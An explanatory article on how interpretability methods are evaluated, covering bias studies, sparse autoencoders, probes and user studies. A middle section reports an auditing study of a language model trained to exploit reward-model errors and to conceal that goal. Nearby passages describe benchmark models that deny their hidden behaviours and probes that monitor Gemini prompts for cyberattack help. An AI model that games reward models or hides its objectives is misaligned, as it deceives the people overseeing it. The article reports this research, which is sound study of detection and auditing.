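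The direction of bias also depends on the setting, so an employer who knew only the American results might guard against the wrong bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written to resemble those of candidates in Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies. They favoured men with Chinese or Caucasian associations over women with Malay or Indian ones, and asking the models for a rationale did not reliably help.

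A model can also represent groups differently even when its decisions show no measurable gap between them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found an activation direction associated with expertise and showed that steering along it changed hiring rates. Activations along this direction differed by race and gender, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. The difference in activations might warn of bias in other settings, but it isn't evidence that any candidate lost an interview.

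These tests do not replace an audit of the software that employers use. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against black applicants, women and older workers. The claims are unproven, but the alleged race and gender biases are the opposite of those Karvonen and Marks measured. Field experiments with human recruiters come closer to real hiring conditions. Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on one by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms and found a 1.6-point advantage for white-sounding names.

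### Race and gender in hospital notes

Medical notes are harder to work with than short invented cases because they are long and can reveal a patient's background indirectly. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies how OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, represents a patient's gender and race. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

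The researchers first had the model describe invented patients. When asked for someone with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94% of the time, although women make up about 76% of American patients with the disease. The researchers then ran the model on "The patient is Male", saved the activations for the last word and copied them, at double strength, into one layer while the model wrote about multiple sclerosis. Every patient it described was then male, and the sample description they published was otherwise much the same as before. Race was harder to change and seemed to be spread over more layers.

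The researchers then took 1,000 real summaries of hospital stays in Boston. All the patients were women with anxiety, and none of the summaries mentioned depression. The researchers replaced words that revealed gender, patched in "male" or "female", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often for patients patched as female than as male. In a similar comparison by race, it answered "yes" 8.25 points more often for patients patched as black than as white. These are averages over four wordings of the question, and the results varied a lot between them, especially for race.

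The experiment shows that these representations can affect answers about real patients. But Ahsan and colleagues did not compare the predictions with later diagnoses, so they could not tell which answers were wrong. They also tested stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt, which produced gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. For gender, patching found roughly the same bias as changing the prompt. The study used one small model, and no hospital was relying on its predictions.

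Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, continued the work with sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models. They first found that labels based on ordinary text could be misleading for medical notes. One direction was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in medical notes it responded to replacement heart valves. They had a language model write new labels from clinical examples.

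Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, yet one direction helped predict whether the patient was black. It responded to "African American", but also to references to cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When the researchers strengthened this direction, the share of "yes" answers to whether a patient would become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. The models' written explanations never mentioned race. The intervention was artificially strong, so these figures don't measure how much race influences ordinary predictions.

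Removing the direction worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent patients who abused cocaine, the smaller model made 88% of them black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the direction lowered it to 46%. But on real notes and more detailed medical scenarios, removing a larger set of race-related directions had almost no effect in three of five tests and a small effect in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected in the one on cocaine abuse.

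In the hiring study, by contrast, prompting failed under realistic conditions and the internal edit worked. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer along the difference between group averages, while Ahsan and Wallace removed sparse autoencoder directions from one layer, or from five in an additional test. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot establish which difference explains the opposite results. A hospital would have to test both prompting and internal edits on its own model and notes.

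### A finding that researchers checked in new patients

Interpretability can also help people learn about the world from what a model has learned. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results of 41,628 patients. Existing models turned each kind of record into a long list of numbers, and sparse autoencoders separated these into 4,285 features. The researchers then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses made one to four years later.

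That makes 604,185 combinations, and with the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 would look significant by chance. Holland and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by the number of combinations, which left 4,463 associations in the first group of 14,652 patients. They fixed this list and checked it in three other groups. They confirmed 69.3% of the associations in a separate group from the original site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, too few patients had laboratory results, but 54.7% of the associations from scans and reports were confirmed.

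One feature corresponded to liver cirrhosis with swollen veins. An increase of one standard deviation in this feature multiplied the odds of a later liver cancer diagnosis by 2.45 in the original group and by 2.55, 1.73 and 1.64 in the other three. Doctors already knew that cirrhosis can lead to liver cancer, so the result mainly confirms that the method can find real risks.

A less familiar feature from the scans seemed to involve the liver and bile ducts. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 91, 93 and 73 of these associations held up in the three other groups. The researchers could not fully identify what it represents. It often occurred in patients without a gallbladder, but this did not explain the associations. The feature may be a sign of disease that radiologists have not described, or a mixture of several known signs.

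An association can recur in new patients without being causal. Fluid in the abdomen can predict liver cancer because cirrhosis leads to both. After Holland and colleagues adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, alcohol, smoking and up to ten related features, only 26.8% remained in the original group, and fewer in the others. Those could still reflect something missing from the records, as with the asthma patients who seemed to be at low risk because they had received better care.

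The features added some predictive value. Holland and colleagues had an AI system search 342,647 medical papers for known markers of 21 diseases. Adding ten features per disease to a model that used these markers raised its average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774 on patients from two of the other groups. The AUC improved clearly for sepsis, from 0.673 to 0.706, but not for dementia.

The random baselines in the previous section are less of a problem here, because a feature that reliably predicts disease is useful even if the original model never used it as a separate concept. But all the patients had needed an abdominal scan, and the diagnoses came from hospital codes, which can be late or wrong. Some patients may already have had the disease when they were scanned. Before doctors could use an unfamiliar feature to decide whom to screen, researchers would have to follow new patients through planned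 examinations.

Researchers can also mistake simple patterns for discoveries. Biologists hope to learn which genes control others by examining attention, the part of a Transformer that determines how strongly one item in the input influences another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) concludes that attention in models of single cells mostly reflects which genes are active together, a pattern researchers can calculate without a neural network.

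In a smaller project, researchers used what they found inside Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood, to build a simple test. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the nine sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to the model's predictions were all closely related to fragment length, which earlier research had not linked to the disease. The researchers trained a logistic regression on measures of fragment length from 81 people and tested it on 25 others. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on chemical marks on the DNA, a more established approach.

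Goodfire says fragment length generalises better than chemical marks, but with 25 people the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for chemical marks. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says tests on larger groups are under way.

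## Comparing with simpler methods and counting the running cost

An engineer who wants to control or monitor a language model usually has simpler options than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), such as putting an instruction in the prompt. In the hiring study, an instruction failed where editing the activations worked, but with the hospital notes the instruction did better than the edit. If researchers compare a new method only with doing nothing, an engineer can't tell whether to expect it to work better than a prompt.

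These are the usual alternatives:

| Simpler method | What the engineer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction to the prompt | Only ordinary use of the model |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour | Examples and a way to change the weights |
| Plain probe | Trains a small classifier on the activations | Labelled examples and access to the activations |
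| Another model | Has a second language model read and judge each text | Payment for the second model's work on every text |

A plain probe is also an interpretability method, but it takes little compute and is well established, which makes it a natural baseline for newer methods. A newer method may be worth using even without better results if it needs less compute or finds something the simpler method would miss.

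### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of getting a language model to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE directions, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, so each concept was supposed to have its own SAE direction. Methods that learn from examples had 144 short texts per concept to train on, half of which expressed the concept.

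The researchers steered the models with each method while the models answered ordinary requests. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any scale makes the overall score zero, so a model can't do well by raving about the bridge and ignoring the question. In a separate test, the researchers used the methods to detect which passages expressed a concept. These are some of the average results:

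| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE direction, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE direction, chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
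| Plain probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to steer and gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one. The plain probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so an engineer can't assume that a direction that works for detecting a concept will also work for steering.

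Bad labels explain most of the SAEs' poor detection. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose whichever direction best fitted the examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words detected the concepts about as well, without using the model's activations. Another language model had written the passages expressing the concepts, and their vocabulary evidently made them easy to recognise. Choosing better directions did not improve steering.

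Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to SAEs. They relabelled SAE directions using posts from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. A direction that was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". They discarded directions that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these directions scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but still below prompting.

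This shows that some SAE directions steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen started with directions that closely matched a tag, while an engineer starts with a concept and may find no good direction for it. They also describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and that damage makes it less suitable for products than for research.

Prompting had an advantage in both studies because the models had been trained to follow instructions and the task was easy to express as an instruction. But steering was a reasonable choice for Anthropic to make with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because simply telling the model that it was not in a test might have made it more suspicious.

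### Detecting a concept when the data are poor

A plain probe needs labelled examples, and it can learn accidental patterns if the examples are few or some labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help in such cases. If each SAE direction stands for a real concept, a probe that uses only a few directions should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

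The researchers collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a New York address was in Manhattan. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 SAE directions whose strength differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these regressions with five standard methods that used the raw activations.

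Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have favoured whichever type had more attempts. The researchers instead imitated an engineer who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The engineer tries every method on a separate validation set and uses the best one on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the test results. Adding an option can make the result worse. For example, if an SAE probe has an AUC of 0.91 on the validation set and an ordinary probe has 0.90, the engineer picks the SAE probe, even if it then gets 0.87 on the test set where the ordinary probe would have got 0.89.

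With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result fell slightly. SAE probes did not help when the researchers cut the training data, to as few as two examples, or made one of the two answers rare. They were also no better than logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

Plain probes usually did better than SAE probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, which is where a probe based on real concepts should have had its greatest advantage. One SAE direction detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, the direction did not activate on the phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64.

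These results seemed to contradict an earlier report from Anthropic that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the activations at the end of each text, while Anthropic's researchers had taken each SAE direction's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement by training an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each fragment of the text, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

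*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, reports that the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to succeed, were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a study reports a success, and readers should check whether the researchers put as much work into the baseline as into their own method.

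### Why Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, but in March 2025 it published mostly negative results on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some useful task easier.

They chose the task of recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, even when the user has disguised them. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with disguises that had not appeared in training.

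Plain probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single SAE direction could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, even in the training data. A probe using about 20 directions could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed about half the gap.

It is unclear why the SAEs did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case a plain probe succeeds by combining many weaker signals. Or the concept may exist and the SAE failed to learn it. A plain probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE lost some of the information.

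The test slightly understates what the SAEs contributed. While preparing the data, the researchers used SAE directions to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and removed them before the final comparison. Without this step, the plain probes might have learned to rely on brackets, although Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time.

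The team decided to give SAE research lower priority based on this experiment, which it thought "not enough to pivot on" by itself, together with the negative results for steering and probing above and similar findings for unlearning. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The clearest successes they knew of were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from using regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when it writes code. They still wanted some researchers to work on SAEs, but to study their limitations rather than improve reconstruction scores.

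### Finding things nobody had thought to look for

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An SAE doesn't need labels, so researchers can use one to find ideas that nobody has had yet. By December 2025 Google DeepMind had concluded that SAEs are powerful for this. One of its examples was the discovery that language models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. But it also concluded that researchers who already have a clear question do better to build a dataset for it.

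Kantamneni and colleagues made a smaller discovery of this kind in a well-known collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE direction seemed to respond to bad grammar, but it was often active on sentences labelled grammatical. The researchers read those sentences and found that many were ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from the collection, and at least two of the three disagreed with the label on about a quarter of them.

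The researchers later realised that a plain logistic regression could also have revealed these errors. But on the sentences with wrong labels, the SAE direction was right considerably more often than the regression. This makes sense because the regression learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE learned its directions without labels.

The best-known test of discovery is an audit of a model with a secret goal. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers taught a language model about a set of such mistakes and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also did other things that, according to what it had been taught, reward models score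 highly, including some that the training had never rewarded. It had apparently acquired the general goal of getting high scores from reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model concealed this goal.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Their techniques included analysing the training data, examining the model with SAEs and testing its behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*. Three of the teams found the goal.

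The result shows that a team can discover a planted goal without knowing what to look for, and that SAEs can be part of a successful investigation. It gives much less evidence of how much the SAEs contributed, because four teams with different members and ideas are too few to compare techniques, and text searches of the training documents also worked well. An SAE would be more valuable to an auditor who had the model but not its training data.

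A fairer comparison needs many models and the same investigator each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference or opposition to AI regulation. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates them using tools chosen by the researchers, who can add or remove one tool and see how the agent's success rate changes.

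### How a probe reads a prompt almost for free

Plain probes, the baseline in these studies, are now used in a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect when a user is asking Gemini for help with a cyberattack. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

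Google could instead have another language model check every prompt. That model would have to process the whole prompt itself, so one about as capable as Gemini could double the cost of the service. A probe avoids most of this work because it uses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway to answer the user. It only performs a small additional calculation on the activations from a layer about halfway through the model.

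The simplest probe scores each fragment of text and averages the scores over the whole prompt. This works badly when a short harmful request is part of a very long prompt, such as one that includes a lot of code. Suppose each harmless fragment scores −1, each of the 20 fragments in a harmful request scores 8, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 fragments, the average is (20 × 8 − 80)/100 = 0.8, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 fragments, the average is (20 × 8 − 9,980)/10,000 ≈ −0.98, so the probe misses the same request.

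Taking the maximum solves this because the highest score is 8 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt is more likely to cause a false alarm. If one harmless fragment in a million gets a high score by accident, a prompt of 1,000 fragments has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000, about the length of Google's long test prompts, has about a 59% chance.

The researchers chose a compromise that averages the scores within every stretch of ten consecutive fragments and takes the highest average. In the example, a single accidental 8 among nine ordinary fragments gives an average of (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1, which is too low to raise an alarm, while ten harmful fragments in a row still average 8. The probe also learns how much weight to give each fragment, as does the attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced as a stronger method to compare SAEs with,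 from which this feature was taken.

### Accuracy and cost of the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones:

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all fragments | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
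| Probe, maximum | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% |

The last column also includes other tests, such as attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google does not want to obstruct ordinary users.

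By this measure, the two language models were slightly more accurate than the selected probe. The paper states in places that its probes outperform the language models. These figures do not support that claim, although the margins of error are wide enough that another test could produce a different order. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

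Because attacks are rare, most alarms would still be false, as with the rare tumours in the previous section. If 100 in a million short prompts are attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about 3,000 harmless ones.

The researchers therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Only the prompts in between go to a language model. When the system passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though here too the margins of error overlap.

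Determined attackers remain a problem for probes and language models alike.

The published error rates were measured on test sets, some based on real user prompts, so they do not show how many attacks the probes have stopped in live use. The project is still one of the clearest examples of interpretability research reaching a product. It succeeded with one of the field's oldest and simplest tools, and most of the work went into problems that an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed, such as very long prompts.

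### What stands in the way of wider use

Google could do this because it runs Gemini itself. A company that rents a closed model usually has no access to its activations, but it can still write a better prompt or pay for a second model to check the first, which is one reason these are the baselines that matter. A company that runs an open-weight model has access to the activations but needs people who know how to use them.

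A probe costs almost nothing to run, but building one takes work and computing power. For Gemini, cybersecurity experts had to write and label both attacks and harmless questions that resemble them. A probe trained directly on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.4%, slightly lower than the selected probe's. But the activations did not fit into the memory of Google's specialised chips, and working around this made training 22 times as expensive. The team also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best result, which helped much less than choosing a better design. Some of this work can be automated. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at ones that also took maximums.

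A probe also needs upkeep. It depends on the activations of one model, so developers have to retrain and retest it when they replace that model. Users' requests also change over time, and a probe trained on last year's prompts may miss new kinds. An instruction in a prompt may also stop working with a new model, but an engineer can rewrite it in minutes.

SAEs are expensive to start using, because somebody has to train one for each layer of interest first. Learning a direction from examples is much cheaper if the concept is known. Each example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent, and examples for 16,000 concepts would cost about $140. An engineer can avoid training SAEs by using a model that already has published ones, such as Gemma 2. Nobody would need to train them if individual neurons were as readable as Cammarata argues.

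There is little published evidence that companies outside the AI industry use these methods. Banks have an obvious motive to use them, since regulators expect banks to understand their models. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two analysts at Barclays, applies mechanistic interpretability to language models in finance. In a podcast for the trade publication Risk.net, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), they discussed their method as a way to monitor AI. This shows that people at a large bank are developing such methods, but not that the bank relies on them in daily business.

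### Whether scores crowd out understanding

Some critics think it is a mistake to judge interpretability research by whether it beats simple baselines. Studying a model's activations takes more work than writing prompts, so researchers who do it start at a disadvantage when methods are compared on results. If only the methods that do best in these comparisons get funding, those that survive will be the ones that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. The Gemini probe, for example, can flag an attack without helping anyone better understand how Gemini works.

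The critics also point to newer methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Such a description might help people catch misbehaviour even if it includes reasoning that never took place.

Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly. The hidden-goal audit did this, because the teams could succeed only by learning something true about the model. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict something that would otherwise be surprising, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user, and then test the prediction.

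This answers the objection only if researchers choose such tasks. Steering scores are weak evidence of understanding, and a method that performs worse than prompting may still have revealed something true. But practical tests can expose a false explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues translated sentences into French to test how well a probe coped with new data, and found that the "living room" direction responded mainly to an English phrase. Someone who examined the direction only on English sentences would have concluded that it stood for the idea of a living room.

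## Testing with the people who will use the explanations

An explanation can describe a model correctly and require almost no resources to produce, yet still fail to improve anyone's decisions. In the apartment-price experiment, even a model with visible weights did not help people catch its worst mistake, which the researchers could learn only by watching people use it. Counts by Suh and colleagues and others suggest that such tests are rare. Small choices in their design can also change the result.

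### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished the three levels of evaluation mentioned earlier, which would look like this for a model that reads X-rays:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job, on the real task or part of it | Radiologists diagnose patients with and without the explanations |
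| Human-grounded | Lay people, on a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and guess the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers count how many features each explanation mentions |

An application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it measures what the explanation is supposed to improve, but it is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend including explanations written by people as a baseline, to see whether the software's explanations help as much as a colleague's would.

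Human-grounded evaluations suit general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best when they have little time. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different one. Functionally grounded evaluations make sense when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of explanation, when a method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

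The cheaper levels of testing are useful only if their results carry over to the real task, and sometimes they don't. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In that experiment, how well explanations helped people predict a model's output did not indicate how well they helped people make decisions. Few jobs involve predicting a model's output, since the software displays it.

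Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a way to screen explanations before recruiting participants. Researchers train a second machine-learning model on exactly what a user would see, including the explanation, and check how often it makes the right decision. If the explanation doesn't help this simulated user, it contains little usable information and an expensive study is probably not worthwhile. If it does help, researchers still have to test it with people, who may overlook or misread the information the model used.

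### Separating the explanation from the prediction

When a hospital introduces a model with explanations, its doctors start receiving predictions and explanations at the same time. If their diagnoses improve, the predictions alone may have caused the improvement.

In a 2018 study, Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, and his colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge from records of past operations which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own judgement alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues consider this good evidence for the system as a whole but no evidence for the explanations, because nobody tested the model without them.

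*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction added 5.2 percentage points, and the further 0.8 points with the saliency map were not statistically significant. A study that didn't test the prediction by itself would have reported the whole six-point gain as a benefit of "explainable AI".

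A careful study needs at least three conditions, in which participants see the case alone, the case with the prediction, or the case with the prediction and the explanation. Ideally, it also has a fourth, in which a meaningless explanation replaces the real one. If people decide better only because an extra box on the screen makes them slow down, the meaningless explanation would help as much as the real one.

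### A fraud experiment in which explanations seemed to help

Two experiments on card fraud used the same analysts, model and explanation methods but led to different conclusions. The model gives each order at an online retailer a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves orders that score below 500 (about 82%) and rejects those above 617 (about 3%). Professional analysts review most of the orders in between, where the model is least certain.

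In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of these analysts approve or decline past orders whose true status was known. The analysts first saw only the order details, then also the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that affected the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

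| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 200 | 62.0% | 60 seconds |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 45 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 46 seconds |

The explanations seemed to raise accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points compared with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the score nor an explanation, so on these figures a retailer that cared only about accuracy would have done best not to show them the model's output.

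Accuracy was probably low because Jesus and colleagues had selected the orders so that half were fraudulent, compared with only about 15% of the orders that analysts normally review. The published error rates imply that the analysts approved roughly three-quarters or more of the orders in every condition, as they might have done at work, and so missed most of the fraud.

### The same analysts under realistic conditions

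Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included some of the first team, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. They kept the true fraud rate of 15% and made sure no analyst saw the same order twice. As in their normal work, analysts could also escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 orders.

There were also two kinds of dummy explanation. One listed features picked at random from those the model used. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or whether the price contained a 4.

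The researchers replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, because some errors cost the retailer more than others. They based the costs on sales records and conversations with the analysts:

- An honest order is worth four times its price: the sale itself, plus three times as much in expected later purchases.
- Blocking an honest order costs 0.8 times its price. The customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, and 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
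- Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

The loss is the cost of the errors as a share of what the honest orders could have brought in:

loss = (0.8 × value of honest orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest orders)

Suppose an analyst reviews ten honest orders and one fraudulent order, each for $100. The honest orders could bring in $4,000. If the analyst blocks one of them, the retailer loses $80, and if the analyst also misses the fraud, it loses another $300. The total loss is $380, or 9.5% of the $4,000.

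This measure can rank decisions very differently from accuracy. An analyst who approved every one of 100 equally large orders, 15 of them fraudulent, would be right 85% of the time. The loss would be (15 × 300)/(85 × 400), or about 13%. That is better accuracy than the real analysts achieved in any condition, and a worse loss:

| What the analysts saw | Loss | Average time | Accuracy | Escalated |
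|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 1.6% |

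The score made the analysts much faster. It also made them more accurate, but mainly because they blocked fewer legitimate orders. They didn't catch more fraud, so the loss hardly changed.

None of the three explanation methods worked better than the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down, and random explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest loss, because they approved more of both the honest and the fraudulent orders. The differences in loss were not statistically significant, even when the researchers tried other plausible costs.

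The times depend partly on assumptions. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated order and treated the senior colleague's decision as correct. The escalation rate was one percentage point higher with SHAP, and that difference accounts for about six of the 16 seconds SHAP seemed to add.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments' results to the less realistic design of the earlier one. This is plausible, particularly for the score, which reduced accuracy in the first experiment and increased it in the second. But they changed several conditions at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. The earlier gain from explanations could also have been due to chance, so explanations may not have helped even in the first experiment.

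### Confidence without better decisions

With explanations, the analysts felt more confident and rated the available information more highly. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase for SHAP was not significant. LIME also had the largest loss.

The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the dummy explanations. They rated the information much lower than when they had no explanation, and their confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone. Yet they made decisions of similar quality and did not escalate more orders. A company could not have learned how the explanations affected its losses by asking its staff which version they preferred.

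Chen and Talwalkar describe a similar result for choosing reviewers for conference papers. Organisers have to compare each paper with what the possible reviewers have written. The researchers designed a simplified version of this task with an expert on peer review and asked other participants to find the best match for a document. Standard explanation methods highlighted the passages that had influenced the matching model. Most participants thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse choices than people who saw only the model's scores.

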